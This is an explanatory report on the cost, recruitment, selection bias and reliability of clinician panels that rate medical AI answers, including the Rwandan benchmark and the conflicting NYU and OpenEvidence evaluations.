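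The right number of evaluators depends on the precision that the decision requires. A minimum of four is an easy rule of thumb, but in the five-point example above, four evaluators would leave an interval of ±0.40. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, cited Hillis and Schartz's recommended minimum of four to justify a panel of four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents, who read 500 cases. The researchers included more residents because they expected residents to differ more from one another.

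Two differences limit the comparison with ratings of AI answers. First, a reader study usually has a reference standard for whether each patient had the disease, so it measures accuracy. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* distinguishes such studies from questionnaires that ask clinicians whether they like a product. Ratings of AI answers fall between the two, because evaluators apply clinical knowledge but usually have no outcome to check their judgments against. Second, the analysis treats readers as a random sample even if they were not chosen at random, so the interval doesn't account for bias in who was recruited.

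### What specialists earn

The cost of a panel depends mainly on what specialists charge for their time. Office Blues' *Radiologists Salary*, which republishes official US statistics, gives radiologists' median wage as $202 an hour and their mean wage as $183 for May 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* reports an average salary of $571,000 for 2025, or about $275 an hour over a standard 2,080-hour year. Radiology is a well-paid specialty, so these figures are probably too high for a panel of family doctors.

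AI companies now hire many specialists to write and grade training material, and this work is similar enough to expert evaluation that its pay rates indicate what evaluation would cost. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

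Typical offers are lower and vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares job listings from November and early December 2026. The median advertised hourly rate ranged across platforms from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law. Part of the spread is because platforms hire in different countries and for different levels of training. Advertised rates may also differ from what people are paid.

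If rating an answer takes ten minutes, pay of $37 to $180 an hour comes to about $6 to $30 per rating. These rates attract people who are looking for such work. Persuading a randomly chosen specialist to take part can cost much more. Marcus and colleagues offered emergency physicians $200 for an 11-minute questionnaire, or about $1,090 an hour.

### A budget for one evaluation

Besides the fee for each rating, a study has to pay for recruitment, training and adjudication (settling disagreements). *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to recruit 12 licensed general practitioners in Rwanda, train them on ten simulated cases, and divide them into four panels of three. Panel members would review each consultation separately, then meet to agree on matters such as the most likely diagnosis.

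Ten practice cases add little to the cost of 12 evaluators, who complete 120 between them. For 150 evaluators the figure is 1,500, which is half as many as the 3,000 ratings in the example. The following budget uses these illustrative prices:

- $200 to recruit each evaluator, including reminders and licence checks
- $150 an hour for ten-minute ratings, or $25 per rating
- ten paid practice ratings per evaluator
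- adjudication of 50 of the 500 answers, each by three specialists for ten minutes

| | 6 evaluators, 500 ratings each | 60 evaluators, 25 each | 150 evaluators, 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | $1,200 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Training | $1,500 | $15,000 | $37,500 |
| Ratings | $75,000 | $37,500 | $75,000 |
| Adjudication | $3,750 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| **Total** | **$81,450** | **$68,250** | **$146,250** |
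| 95% interval | ±0.33 | ±0.12 | ±0.09 |

The panel of 60 costs less than the panel of six and gives an interval about a third as wide, because less of the money goes to repeated ratings from the same people. The largest panel also provides more ratings than the study needs. If its members each rated ten answers instead of 20, the study would save $37,500 and the interval would widen only from ±0.087 to ±0.090.

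The best number of ratings per evaluator follows from the variance formula. Let *F* be the fixed cost of adding an evaluator, *c* the cost of a rating and *m* the number of ratings that each evaluator gives. A budget *B* then pays for *B*/(*F* + *cm*) evaluators. For a fixed set of questions, the part of the variance that the researchers can still reduce is

$$\frac{(F + cm)\left(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2/m\right)}{B}$$

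This is smallest when

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{F}{c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_r^2}}$$

With *F* = $450 and *c* = $25, the answer is about seven ratings per specialist. Researchers may still want more, since it is hard to tell from so few ratings whether a specialist is careless or unusually strict. But 500 ratings at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, which few practising specialists can spare.

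Adjudication improves individual verdicts, but after two evaluators discuss an answer, their scores are no longer independent, and their remaining disagreement understates how much specialists differ. Researchers can avoid this by saving the original scores before any discussion.

Each new AI model produces new answers that evaluators must be paid to rate. If the same 60 evaluators returned and needed no further training, each additional model would cost $41,250, and four models in a year would cost $192,000. Recruiting a new panel each time would raise this total to $273,000. A returning panel also makes it easier to compare models over time, because the same people, strict or lenient, score every model.

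### The Rwandan benchmark

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) report real prices from a much cheaper labour market. They collected 5,609 usable questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Five language models, all since superseded, answered the questions, and local nurses or general practitioners also answered most of them. Six clinicians then rated the answers to 524 of the questions on 11 criteria, using a five-point scale.

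The evaluators received $9.17 per assessment, more than general practitioners ($5.43) or senior nurses ($3.80) received for writing an answer. If both evaluators of each response received this fee, grading the roughly 3,000 responses cost about $55,000.

The study also paid for work done before grading. Nurses screened 7,143 submitted questions at $0.48 each, or about $3,400 in total. Linguists reviewed 5,609 questions at $1.13 each, or about $6,300, and the clinicians' 5,422 written answers cost between $20,600 and $29,400. The health workers themselves received travel costs and smartphones but no fee.

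The six evaluators worked in two groups, each with two scorers and a supervisor, so only four people scored responses and each response had two scores. When a pair's scores differed by more than a point, the two scorers discussed them, and Rutunda and colleagues dropped the 18 questions on which a pair could not agree. The best two models averaged 4.49 and 4.48, which is much too close to rank them on four people's judgment. The best model's lead over local general practitioners was far larger, at 0.83 points, although the evaluators seemed to favour the models' longer and more structured answers.

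Rutunda and colleagues then considered what it would cost to check a national service. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question per working day, and checking an answer cost a tenth of the $9.17 fee, they calculated that the annual cost would exceed $13 million. They do not state the number of working days, but 240 to 250 reproduces the figure:

$$60{,}000 \times \$0.917 \approx \$55{,}000 \text{ per day}$$

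$$\$55{,}000 \times 240 \approx \$13.2 \text{ million per year}$$

Over 250 days, the total is $13.8 million. At the full fee, it would be between $132 million and $138 million. Clinicians' time is also a constraint. If each assessment took ten minutes, 60,000 a day would occupy 1,250 clinicians full time.

The projection assumes that specialists check every answer, as a service would do to catch individual mistakes. Estimating the average quality of the answers is much cheaper, because the precision of the estimate hardly depends on the total number of answers. At $9.17 each, 3,000 ratings cost about $27,500, so four such evaluations a year would cost about $110,000 in fees. But a sample would miss most rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, 500 sampled answers would probably contain none, while the national service would give about 60 dangerous answers a day.

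### The price of an AI judge

AI judges make it affordable to check every answer. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges grade the Rwandan responses. The most expensive cost about $0.12 per evaluation, about 1/75 of the clinicians' fee. At that price, checking one question per health worker per working day would cost $1.7–1.8 million a year. This is still a large sum for such a service, since generating an answer cost less than half a cent.

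The price per rating leaves out the human ratings that researchers need to find out whether the judge can be trusted. Suppose that validating a judge takes 3,000 human ratings at the Rwandan fee, and that the judge then grades *N* answers. The full cost per answer is

$$\$0.12 + \frac{\$27{,}510}{N}$$

An AI judge costs $9.29 per answer when it grades 3,000 answers, slightly more than paying clinicians to do the grading. The cost falls to $0.40 per answer for 100,000 answers, and to barely above $0.12 for a year of the national service's answers. An AI judge is therefore cheap only when it grades many more answers than the humans did. Researchers also have to pay for validation again if a new judge, rubric or language makes the old results unreliable.

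Researchers can also combine a few human ratings with many AI ratings. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for dividing a fixed budget between the two. However, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, no method for deciding how many items need human review is widely adopted.

A service that uses an AI judge to catch mistakes must also pay people to examine the answers the judge flags. If the judge flagged 5% of the 60,000 daily answers in Rwanda, clinicians would have 3,000 to review each day. At $9.17 each, that would cost about $6.6 million a year, nearly four times as much as the judge.

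## How convenience panels form and how selection distorts their ratings

Most published evaluations of medical AI rely on a few clinicians whom the researchers could reach without a register or a recruitment budget. In most of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 20 or fewer people rated the answers, and only three studies recruited more than 50. For tasks that concern clinicians, most evaluators worked at the same institution. The median panel was smallest, at two evaluators, for systems that help clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment, compared with four for systems that educate patients. Tam and colleagues suggest that people qualified to judge clinical decisions are harder and more expensive to recruit.

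Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, counted the evaluators in 71 studies published between 2023 and July 2025. Adding up their figures for clinical care and public health gives these totals:

| Evaluators in the panel | Studies |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22 |
| 3 to 5 | 25 |
| 6 or more | 21 |
| Makeup of the panel unclear | 3 |

Two-thirds of the studies had five evaluators or fewer. In 51 of the 71, every evaluator was a clinician from the same specialty. Yang and colleagues also point out that some panels did not suit the question. For example, clinicians rated how understandable or empathetic answers were, although patients would be reading them.

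### How evaluators come to join

Researchers often recruit first from their own workplace and nearby institutions. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) recruited 33 clinicians through three Flemish hospitals and two local associations of general practitioners. The 31 who finished each rated GPT-4o's summaries of 30 hospital discharge letters. Eight worked at Ghent University Hospital, where the researchers are based. This panel is larger and more varied than most, but its members all came from one small region and had all agreed to spend time on a project about AI.

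Other panels form by word of mouth. For *Menstrual Health Education Using a Specialized Large Language Model in India*, Adhikary, Motiyani and colleagues (2025) asked six people with experience in gynaecological or sexual health to pick the best of several answers to each of 200 questions. Another 12 practitioners chatted with the system and rated it. The researchers found all 18 through professional contacts and personal referrals, and paid none of them. Ten of the 18 were still in training, so the panel's judgments are weak evidence of how experienced gynaecologists would rate the system.

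Adhikary and colleagues recruited ordinary users through open calls on university noticeboards, professional forums and social media. Of the 200 volunteers, 144 lived in cities and only ten in rural areas, although they had rewritten some of the system's training questions from the perspective of rural women. The researchers acknowledge that the unpaid volunteers may have had an unusual interest in the subject.

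A hospital or health authority can also forward an invitation to its staff, as municipal managers did for the Brazilian primary-care panel. This reaches many people at almost no cost, but only those who read such emails and have time to spare reply.

A company can ask its users to rate its product's answers. Even a random sample of current users leaves out people who tried the product and gave up on it, and they might well have given it the lowest ratings.

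Paid online networks are quicker. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, offers access to more than 20,000 health professionals in over 35 specialties, according to an article on its website (Denison, 2026, *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare*). Clinicians can join only by invitation, and Prolific checks their credentials against professional registers. For one AI company, it assembled 20 clinicians who reviewed health conversations and medical images in seven rounds over eight months.

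A panel like this is qualified and easy to bring back to evaluate the next model. But its members have all chosen to do paid online work for AI companies. Prolific can also test clinicians on how well they judge an AI system's behaviour, which may screen out competent clinicians whose standards differ from the test writer's.

### When selection biases a score

Selection biases a panel's average score only when joining is related to how people rate. If dermatologists join because they are free on Thursdays, and being free on Thursdays has nothing to do with how they rate, the panel may be unusual, but its average will differ from that of all dermatologists only by chance.

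Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error. Let *N* be the number of specialists in the population and *n* the number in the panel. Let *J* equal 1 for each specialist who joins and 0 for everyone else, and let *Y* be the rating that each would give. The panel's average is the population average of *J* × *Y* divided by the population average of *J*, which is *n*/*N*. Subtracting the population average of *Y* leaves

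$$\bar{Y}_{\text{panel}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{population}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(J, Y)}{n/N}$$

This has the same form as the earlier approximation for non-response bias, but *J* records who actually joined, not each person's chance of joining. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *J* is √[(*n*/*N*)(1 − *n*/*N*)]. Substituting this gives Meng's identity:

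$$\bar{Y}_{\text{panel}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{population}} = \operatorname{corr}(J, Y) \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y$$

If 149 evaluators, the number who finished the 2026 evaluation of clinical AI tools, stand for a population of one million, the square root is √(999,851/149), or about 81.9. A correlation of 0.0037 between joining and rating then shifts the average by 0.0037 × 81.9 = 0.30 standard deviations.

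The average rating from *k* randomly chosen specialists has a typical error of 1/√*k* standard deviations, which is 0.3 when *k* is about 11. The average rating from the 149 volunteers is therefore about as accurate as one from 11 specialists drawn at random.

The correlation of 0.0037 is so small only because so few of the million people join. Suppose half of all specialists would rate the system one standard deviation above the average and the other half one below. The error reaches 0.3 standard deviations if 97 of the 149 evaluators come from the favourable half and 52 from the other, which requires favourable specialists to be only 1.9 times as likely to join as the others.

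Nobody can calculate the correlation from the panel's ratings alone, because *J* equals 1 for everyone in the panel. The calculation also requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

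Specialists' opinions of an AI system have no such benchmark, but researchers can still work out how strong selection would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose two systems are equal, with half of all specialists preferring each by the same amount. If specialists who prefer one system were 1.22 times as likely to join the panel as those who prefer the other, that system would appear to lead by 0.1 standard deviations of the difference between an evaluator's two ratings. A lead of 0.3 standard deviations would require them to be about 1.9 times as likely to join.

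### Why more volunteers do not remove the bias

Like the panel of teaching-hospital dermatologists described earlier, a larger panel recruited in the same way keeps its bias, here 0.3 standard deviations. Meanwhile the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. The table shows this for the population of one million, with intervals in standard deviations:

| Panel | Nominal 95% interval | Share of such intervals that contain the true average | Correlation between joining and rating |
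|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±0.80 | 89% | 0.0007 |
| 30 | ±0.36 | 62% | 0.0016 |
| 149 | ±0.16 | 4% | 0.0037 |
| 1,490 | ±0.05 | Practically none | 0.0116 |

The small panels are just as biased, but their wide intervals usually include the true value anyway. Larger panels with the same bias have narrower intervals, which are more likely to miss it. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

COVID-19 vaccination in the United States offered a rare chance to observe the paradox, because survey estimates could be checked against official counts of doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those counts. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points by May 2021. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses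 per wave overestimated it by 14 points.

The third survey used a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses. The survey had only about 1,000 responses per wave and its estimate was 4.2 points off in May, but its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's estimate in April was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

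Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped to run the Facebook survey, object in *Big data, big problems* that the correlation is a poor measure of recruitment quality. Their example has two groups of equal size. People in the less willing group are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of the more willing group is vaccinated, the survey's estimate is 18% and the true rate is 15%. When 80% of that group is vaccinated, the estimate is 72% and the true rate is 60%. The gap grows from 3 points to 12, and the correlation also rises, although nobody has become more or less likely to answer.

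The last column of the table above illustrates the same objection, since the correlation rises with the size of the panel even though recruitment stays the same. Researchers who measure the selection error for one AI system therefore cannot assume the same error for the next. If a new system divides specialists more sharply, the same volunteers will produce a larger error.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also argue that a biased sample can be good enough for other purposes, such as tracking trends and comparing places, which their survey was designed to do. By early May 2021, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate was close to the official one, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.8. The match was poor in late March because the states' rates still differed little. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that even then, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well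 as the survey did.

A volunteer panel can rank AI systems correctly if selection raises all their scores by about the same amount. It can get the ranking wrong if, for example, the volunteers are unusually fond of long answers and one system writes longer answers than the others.

### Quotas and specialty matching

With quotas, researchers decide in advance how many evaluators to accept from each group, such as 40 hospital doctors and 60 general practitioners, so that the panel has the same mix of these groups as the profession. Quotas remove the selection bias only if, within each group, the people who join give ratings similar to those the people who don't join would give.

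A similar method fell short in the election survey that Meng analysed. The polling company YouGov drew most respondents from its online panel of volunteers, and chose whom to invite by matching panel members to a representative sample of US adults. The people who answered were still slightly less likely to support Trump than voters were. Matching can balance the traits used for matching, but two people who share those traits may still differ both in how they vote and in whether they answer surveys.

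Specialty matching means giving each question to evaluators from the relevant field, mainly to make sure they understand the question. It also corrects selection bias if the differences in ratings come from specialty and the evaluators from each field are typical of that field.

In the Flemish study, how much of a summary's content a clinician had marked as correct predicted their overall rating of it, but their specialty did not. Changing the mix of specialties would therefore have done little to correct the ratings. But Deschepper and colleagues had only 31 evaluators, too few to rule out a moderate difference between specialties, and discharge letters are familiar to doctors in every field. Specialty may matter more for questions about a rare heart condition, for example.

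### Weighting and modelling the ratings

Post-stratification corrects a panel's balance after the ratings are collected. Researchers weight each evaluator by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. The same dermatologists would average 3.2 in teaching hospitals, 4.0 elsewhere and 3.76 overall. If 60% of a panel comes from teaching hospitals, instead of the true 30%, its unweighted average is 3.52. Weights of 0.5 for those evaluators and 1.75 for the others bring the average to 3.76.

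The correction works here because the evaluators in each group are typical of that group. Suppose instead that the dermatologists who joined from outside teaching hospitals were AI enthusiasts who rated the answer 4.4. The unweighted average is then 3.68, which is nearly right because the two biases happen to offset each other. The weighted average is 4.04, so weighting increases the error from 0.08 to 0.28.

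Even careful weighting can leave a large error, as it did in the Census Bureau's vaccination survey. People with no education beyond high school made up 14% of its respondents in late March 2021 but 39% of US adults. Weighting brought their share to 39% and also adjusted for age, sex, race and state, but the survey still overestimated the vaccination rate by 14 percentage points in May. Vaccinated people were probably more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, education and race. Some respondents may also have claimed a vaccination they had not had.

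Weighting also reduces precision, because a few respondents get large weights. In the Census Bureau's survey, weighting widened the intervals about as much as discarding three-quarters of the responses would have. Even so, the official figure fell outside the intervals in almost every wave.

Post-stratification also fails when the groups are too small. Thirty specialties, four regions and two kinds of workplace make 240 combinations, so a panel of 149 leaves at least 91 of them empty. In multilevel regression with post-stratification, researchers fit a model that predicts ratings from specialty, region and workplace, and use it to estimate the average rating in every combination, including the empty ones. They then average these estimates, weighting each by the number of specialists in that combination in the population.

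For a combination with few evaluators, the model relies mostly on what similar groups suggest. Suppose that ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 0.8, and that the groups' true averages typically differ from the model's prediction by 0.3. The weight on a group's own average is then

$$\frac{n_g}{n_g + 0.8^2/0.3^2} \approx \frac{n_g}{n_g + 7.1}$$

where *n*_g is the number of evaluators in the group. If two evaluators average 4.5 and the model predicts 3.8, the weight is 0.22 and the estimate is 3.95. With 30 evaluators, the weight rises to 0.81 and the estimate to 4.37.

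The method requires a reasonable model and a count of the specialists in every combination. Like post-stratification, it assumes that the people who join are typical of their combination, so it fails when selection depends on something outside the model. In the earlier example, an excess of AI enthusiasts raised a panel's average from 3.6 to 3.83. If the same thing happens in every specialty and region, the model will estimate about 3.83 for each of them, and weighting by population counts will not correct the error.

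Professional registers do not record enthusiasm for AI, but researchers could estimate it. They could post a one-minute questionnaire, with cash enclosed, to a random sample of the profession, ask how often each person uses AI, and weight the evaluation panel to match the answers. Ipsos did something similar when it weighted six of its 11 waves by political party, using another poll's figures. Some people would not respond to the questionnaire either, but far more people will answer one question than rate 20 answers.

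### False identities and chatbot use

Quotas and weights are useful only if evaluators are who they claim to be and do the rating themselves. On open crowdsourcing sites, researchers often know little about who is answering. In one study that Tam and colleagues reviewed, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave each of 2,995 sentences seven ratings. The researchers had little control over the workers' reading level or language skills.

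Asking people for their profession is a weak check when the work is paid, because a non-specialist who wants the fee has a reason to lie. Hawa and colleagues identified the non-neurologists among their respondents only because those people said so. Checking a professional register is safer, but it proves only that a licence exists, and someone other than its holder could be doing the work. Denison reports that fewer than one in seven applicants to Prolific's health network reach the stage at which the company verifies them. Applicants may drop out for many reasons, so this figure is not a fraud rate.

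A genuine specialist may also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its rating, and the study then counts an AI judge's rating as a human one. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Judging mainly by records of copying and pasting, they suspected chatbot use in fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.

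All the participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so a good record did not screen out chatbot users. Standard attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option, do little to help either, because chatbots can pass them. Xu and Malkin found no sign of chatbot use among 50 people on Prolific they had asked not to use AI. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell.

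Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them with 712,930 tasks the workers had submitted since December 2022. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, it contributed to only 1.0% of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those assisted submissions.

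About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers. Prolific's optional detector would miss these because it examines only free text. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI.

Expert evaluations may involve more chatbot use than this average, because Sehgal and colleagues found it more often in longer and better-paid tasks. They also had no records from other AI services, which three-quarters of the workers used. But their sample consisted of regular ChatGPT users and was not drawn from specialists, who may behave differently. Fully automated agents seem to be a smaller problem for now, since they make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, according to research that Sehgal and colleagues cite.

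If chatbots supply 1% of the ratings and score answers one point higher than people do, the average rises by 0.01 points. But a few people account for most of the chatbot use, so the error in a small panel can be much larger. If one of six evaluators uses a chatbot for every rating, the average rises by 0.17 points. If two of them use the same chatbot, their ratings may also agree closely, which makes the panel look more reliable than it is.

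Meng's identity does not cover this kind of error, because it assumes that each recorded rating is the person's own. Reinhart and Tibshirani illustrate the problem with an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. If half the population is vaccinated, even a perfect random sample will then give an estimate of 100%.

A rating is a single click, so researchers cannot look for a chatbot's writing style in it. They can record when an evaluator copies a question or switches to another window, as Xu and Malkin did, although people also switch windows to look things up. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs about each worker across many studies. That suits a problem in which a few people cause most of the cases, but only the platform has the necessary records.

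## What happens to results when the human evaluators change

If a panel's makeup affects its ratings, two panels can rank the same AI systems in opposite orders. Two evaluations from June 2026 compared general-purpose language models with OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Twelve physicians from one institution preferred the general-purpose models, while 149 physicians from 36 US states preferred OpenEvidence. The change of evaluators may explain the opposite results, but so may differences in the questions, rating methods and model versions.

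### Two evaluations with opposite verdicts

The evaluation that favoured general-purpose models began without a panel of clinicians. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested OpenEvidence and its rival UpToDate Expert AI on 1,000 items from two public test sets, HealthBench and the exam-style MedQA. According to the review history described in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, peer reviewers objected that the tests, the scoring rules and the general-purpose models shared too much of their origin. The researchers responded by adding 100 questions that physicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal version of ChatGPT.

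The expanded study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that three of the 12 physicians rated each answer to the 100 questions for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The panel also rated Google's AI search summaries, bringing the number of systems to six. If every system answered every question, there were 600 answers and 1,800 ratings, or about 150 per physician.

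The general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools on average and on most individual questions, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. OpenEvidence and UpToDate did about as well as Google's summaries.

Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached a group led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, about another comparison. The result was *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, and emailed and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and Feng followed a plan fixed in advance and analysed the ratings without knowing which system was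 which.

The company sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, all from a single week in June. An AI model reworded them slightly to remove identifying details. Each physician received up to 18 questions from their own specialty, with answers from two randomly chosen systems side by side. Two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the rest also saw citations. The final data set has 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions.

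| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | NYU physicians' queries to an internal ChatGPT | Physicians' queries to OpenEvidence |
| Evaluators | 12 physicians from one institution | 149 physicians from 36 states, out of 12,000 invited |
| Specialty matching | None known | Yes |
| Task | Score each answer alone, on four-point scales | Compare two answers on five dimensions |
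| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Researchers typed in each question by hand | Automated, through a programming interface |
| Who ran the rating | The researchers | OpenEvidence, under a plan agreed with the researchers |
| Verdict | General-purpose models ahead | OpenEvidence ahead |

### How large OpenEvidence's lead was

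Feng and colleagues measured each system by its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For example, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of direct comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points. The remaining 40.3% were ties.

When physicians saw only text, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy, averaged over all three opponents, was 24.7 points (95% interval 18.4 to 30.8). The differences for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, at −1.5 and −2.1, and GPT-5.5's was −21.1. OpenEvidence's lead was larger on the other four dimensions, ranging from 26.2 points on verifiability to 38.8 on source quality.

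Much of OpenEvidence's lead came from mild preferences. Its lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points when only "much better" counted as a win. The lead was 35.9 points when OpenEvidence's answer was the longer of the two and 17.2 when it was the shorter, so longer answers explain part of the lead but not all of it.

When physicians could see citations, the lead grew to 35.7 points on accuracy and 59.7 on verifiability. Citations are useful to doctors, but they can also reveal which system wrote an answer, so Feng and colleagues based their main result on the text alone.

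### Users and non-users of OpenEvidence

Doctors who already use OpenEvidence may have grown used to its style. They were also more likely to take part: 1.6% of the invited users finished the evaluation, compared with 1.0% of the invited non-users. As a result, users made up 42% of the people invited and 52% of those who finished. Feng and colleagues therefore calculated OpenEvidence's win difference separately for each group:

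| Dimension | Users | Non-users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.8 | 22.6 | 11.2 |
| Clinical utility | 41.2 | 28.7 | 12.5 |
| Source quality | 46.7 | 44.3 | 2.4 |
| Completeness | 44.3 | 30.6 | 13.7 |
| Verifiability | 40.6 | 33.7 | 6.9 |

These figures seem to include the physicians who saw citations, so they are not directly comparable with the 24.7 points above. If the two groups' errors are independent, the difference on accuracy has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21 points. Users probably favour OpenEvidence more than non-users do, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

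Correcting the balance between OpenEvidence users and non-users would change little. Weighting the accuracy figures by each group's share of the panel gives an average of 28.5 points. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US physicians use it, and weighting by that share gives 27.1 points. A panel made up entirely of non-users would still have put OpenEvidence first.

This correction assumes that the non-users who finished are typical of all non-users, although 99% of those invited did not finish. Suppose that half of all non-users favour OpenEvidence by 50 points and half oppose it by 50. Those in favour would have to be about 2.6 times as likely to finish to produce a lead of 22.6 points, for example at rates of 1.5% and 0.6%. A gap of that size is possible at such low rates. But people who had never had an account could hardly have taken part because they liked OpenEvidence's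 answers. Those who finished would have to differ from other non-users in some other way, such as a taste for detailed answers that busy doctors don't share.

### Why the panels alone cannot explain the contradiction

The choice of questions may matter as much as the choice of evaluators. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU study, told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions, while those put to OpenEvidence were far longer. Doctors may also take particular kinds of questions to a specialised tool, and its developers have tuned it for those. Feng and colleagues also had their physicians rate answers to 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence still came first, but its accuracy lead was 14.1 points. So the source of the questions may account for some of its lead with this panel, though probably not all of it.

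The rating method also differed. A physician who scores one answer at a time may give both systems a 3 and miss a difference that would be obvious side by side. That could shrink a lead, but it is less clear how it could reverse one. The general-purpose models in Feng's study were mostly newer, which if anything should have helped them against OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence may have changed too, but this is hard to check because it has no public version numbers.

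Both studies also involved people with an interest in the result. OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of not disclosing that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stood by the results and replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required. In Feng's study, the company whose product won chose the sample of questions and ran the survey. However, the researchers have published the questions, answers and ratings for others to check.

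Broader panels don't always favour OpenEvidence. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded panel from several centres rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical AI system. But clinical tools did better than general-purpose models on NOHARM, a safety test led by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. It scores answers against a prepared list of possible recommendations, each rated for harm. Palmer reports that four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models.

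### A design that would isolate the panel's effect

To find out how much the panels matter, researchers would have to give the same answers to both. Write *D*(panel, questions) for OpenEvidence's lead over the general-purpose models, with the model versions and rating method held fixed. The difference between the two studies then splits into two parts:

$$D(\text{US},\text{OE}) - D(\text{NYU},\text{NYU}) = \underbrace{D(\text{US},\text{NYU}) - D(\text{NYU},\text{NYU})}_{\text{effect of the panel}} + \underbrace{D(\text{US},\text{OE}) - D(\text{US},\text{NYU})}_{\text{effect of the questions}}$$

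Here "US" is the nationwide panel and "OE" is the set of questions put to OpenEvidence. Neither study measured *D*(US, NYU), the nationwide panel's verdict on NYU's questions. Suppose the NYU study had found a lead of −20 points and Feng's study had found +25 on the same scale. If the nationwide panel gave −15 on NYU's questions, the panels would explain 5 points of the 45-point difference and the questions would explain 40. If it gave +20, the panels would explain 40 points and the questions 5.

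Having NYU's panel rate the OpenEvidence questions, the missing fourth combination, would show whether the panel's effect is the same on both question sets. The effect might differ if, for instance, NYU's physicians are stricter about long questions outside their own specialty. Researchers could also isolate the effect of the rating method by having every physician score half of the answers one at a time and compare the other half in pairs. They could also assign some questions by specialty and others at random.

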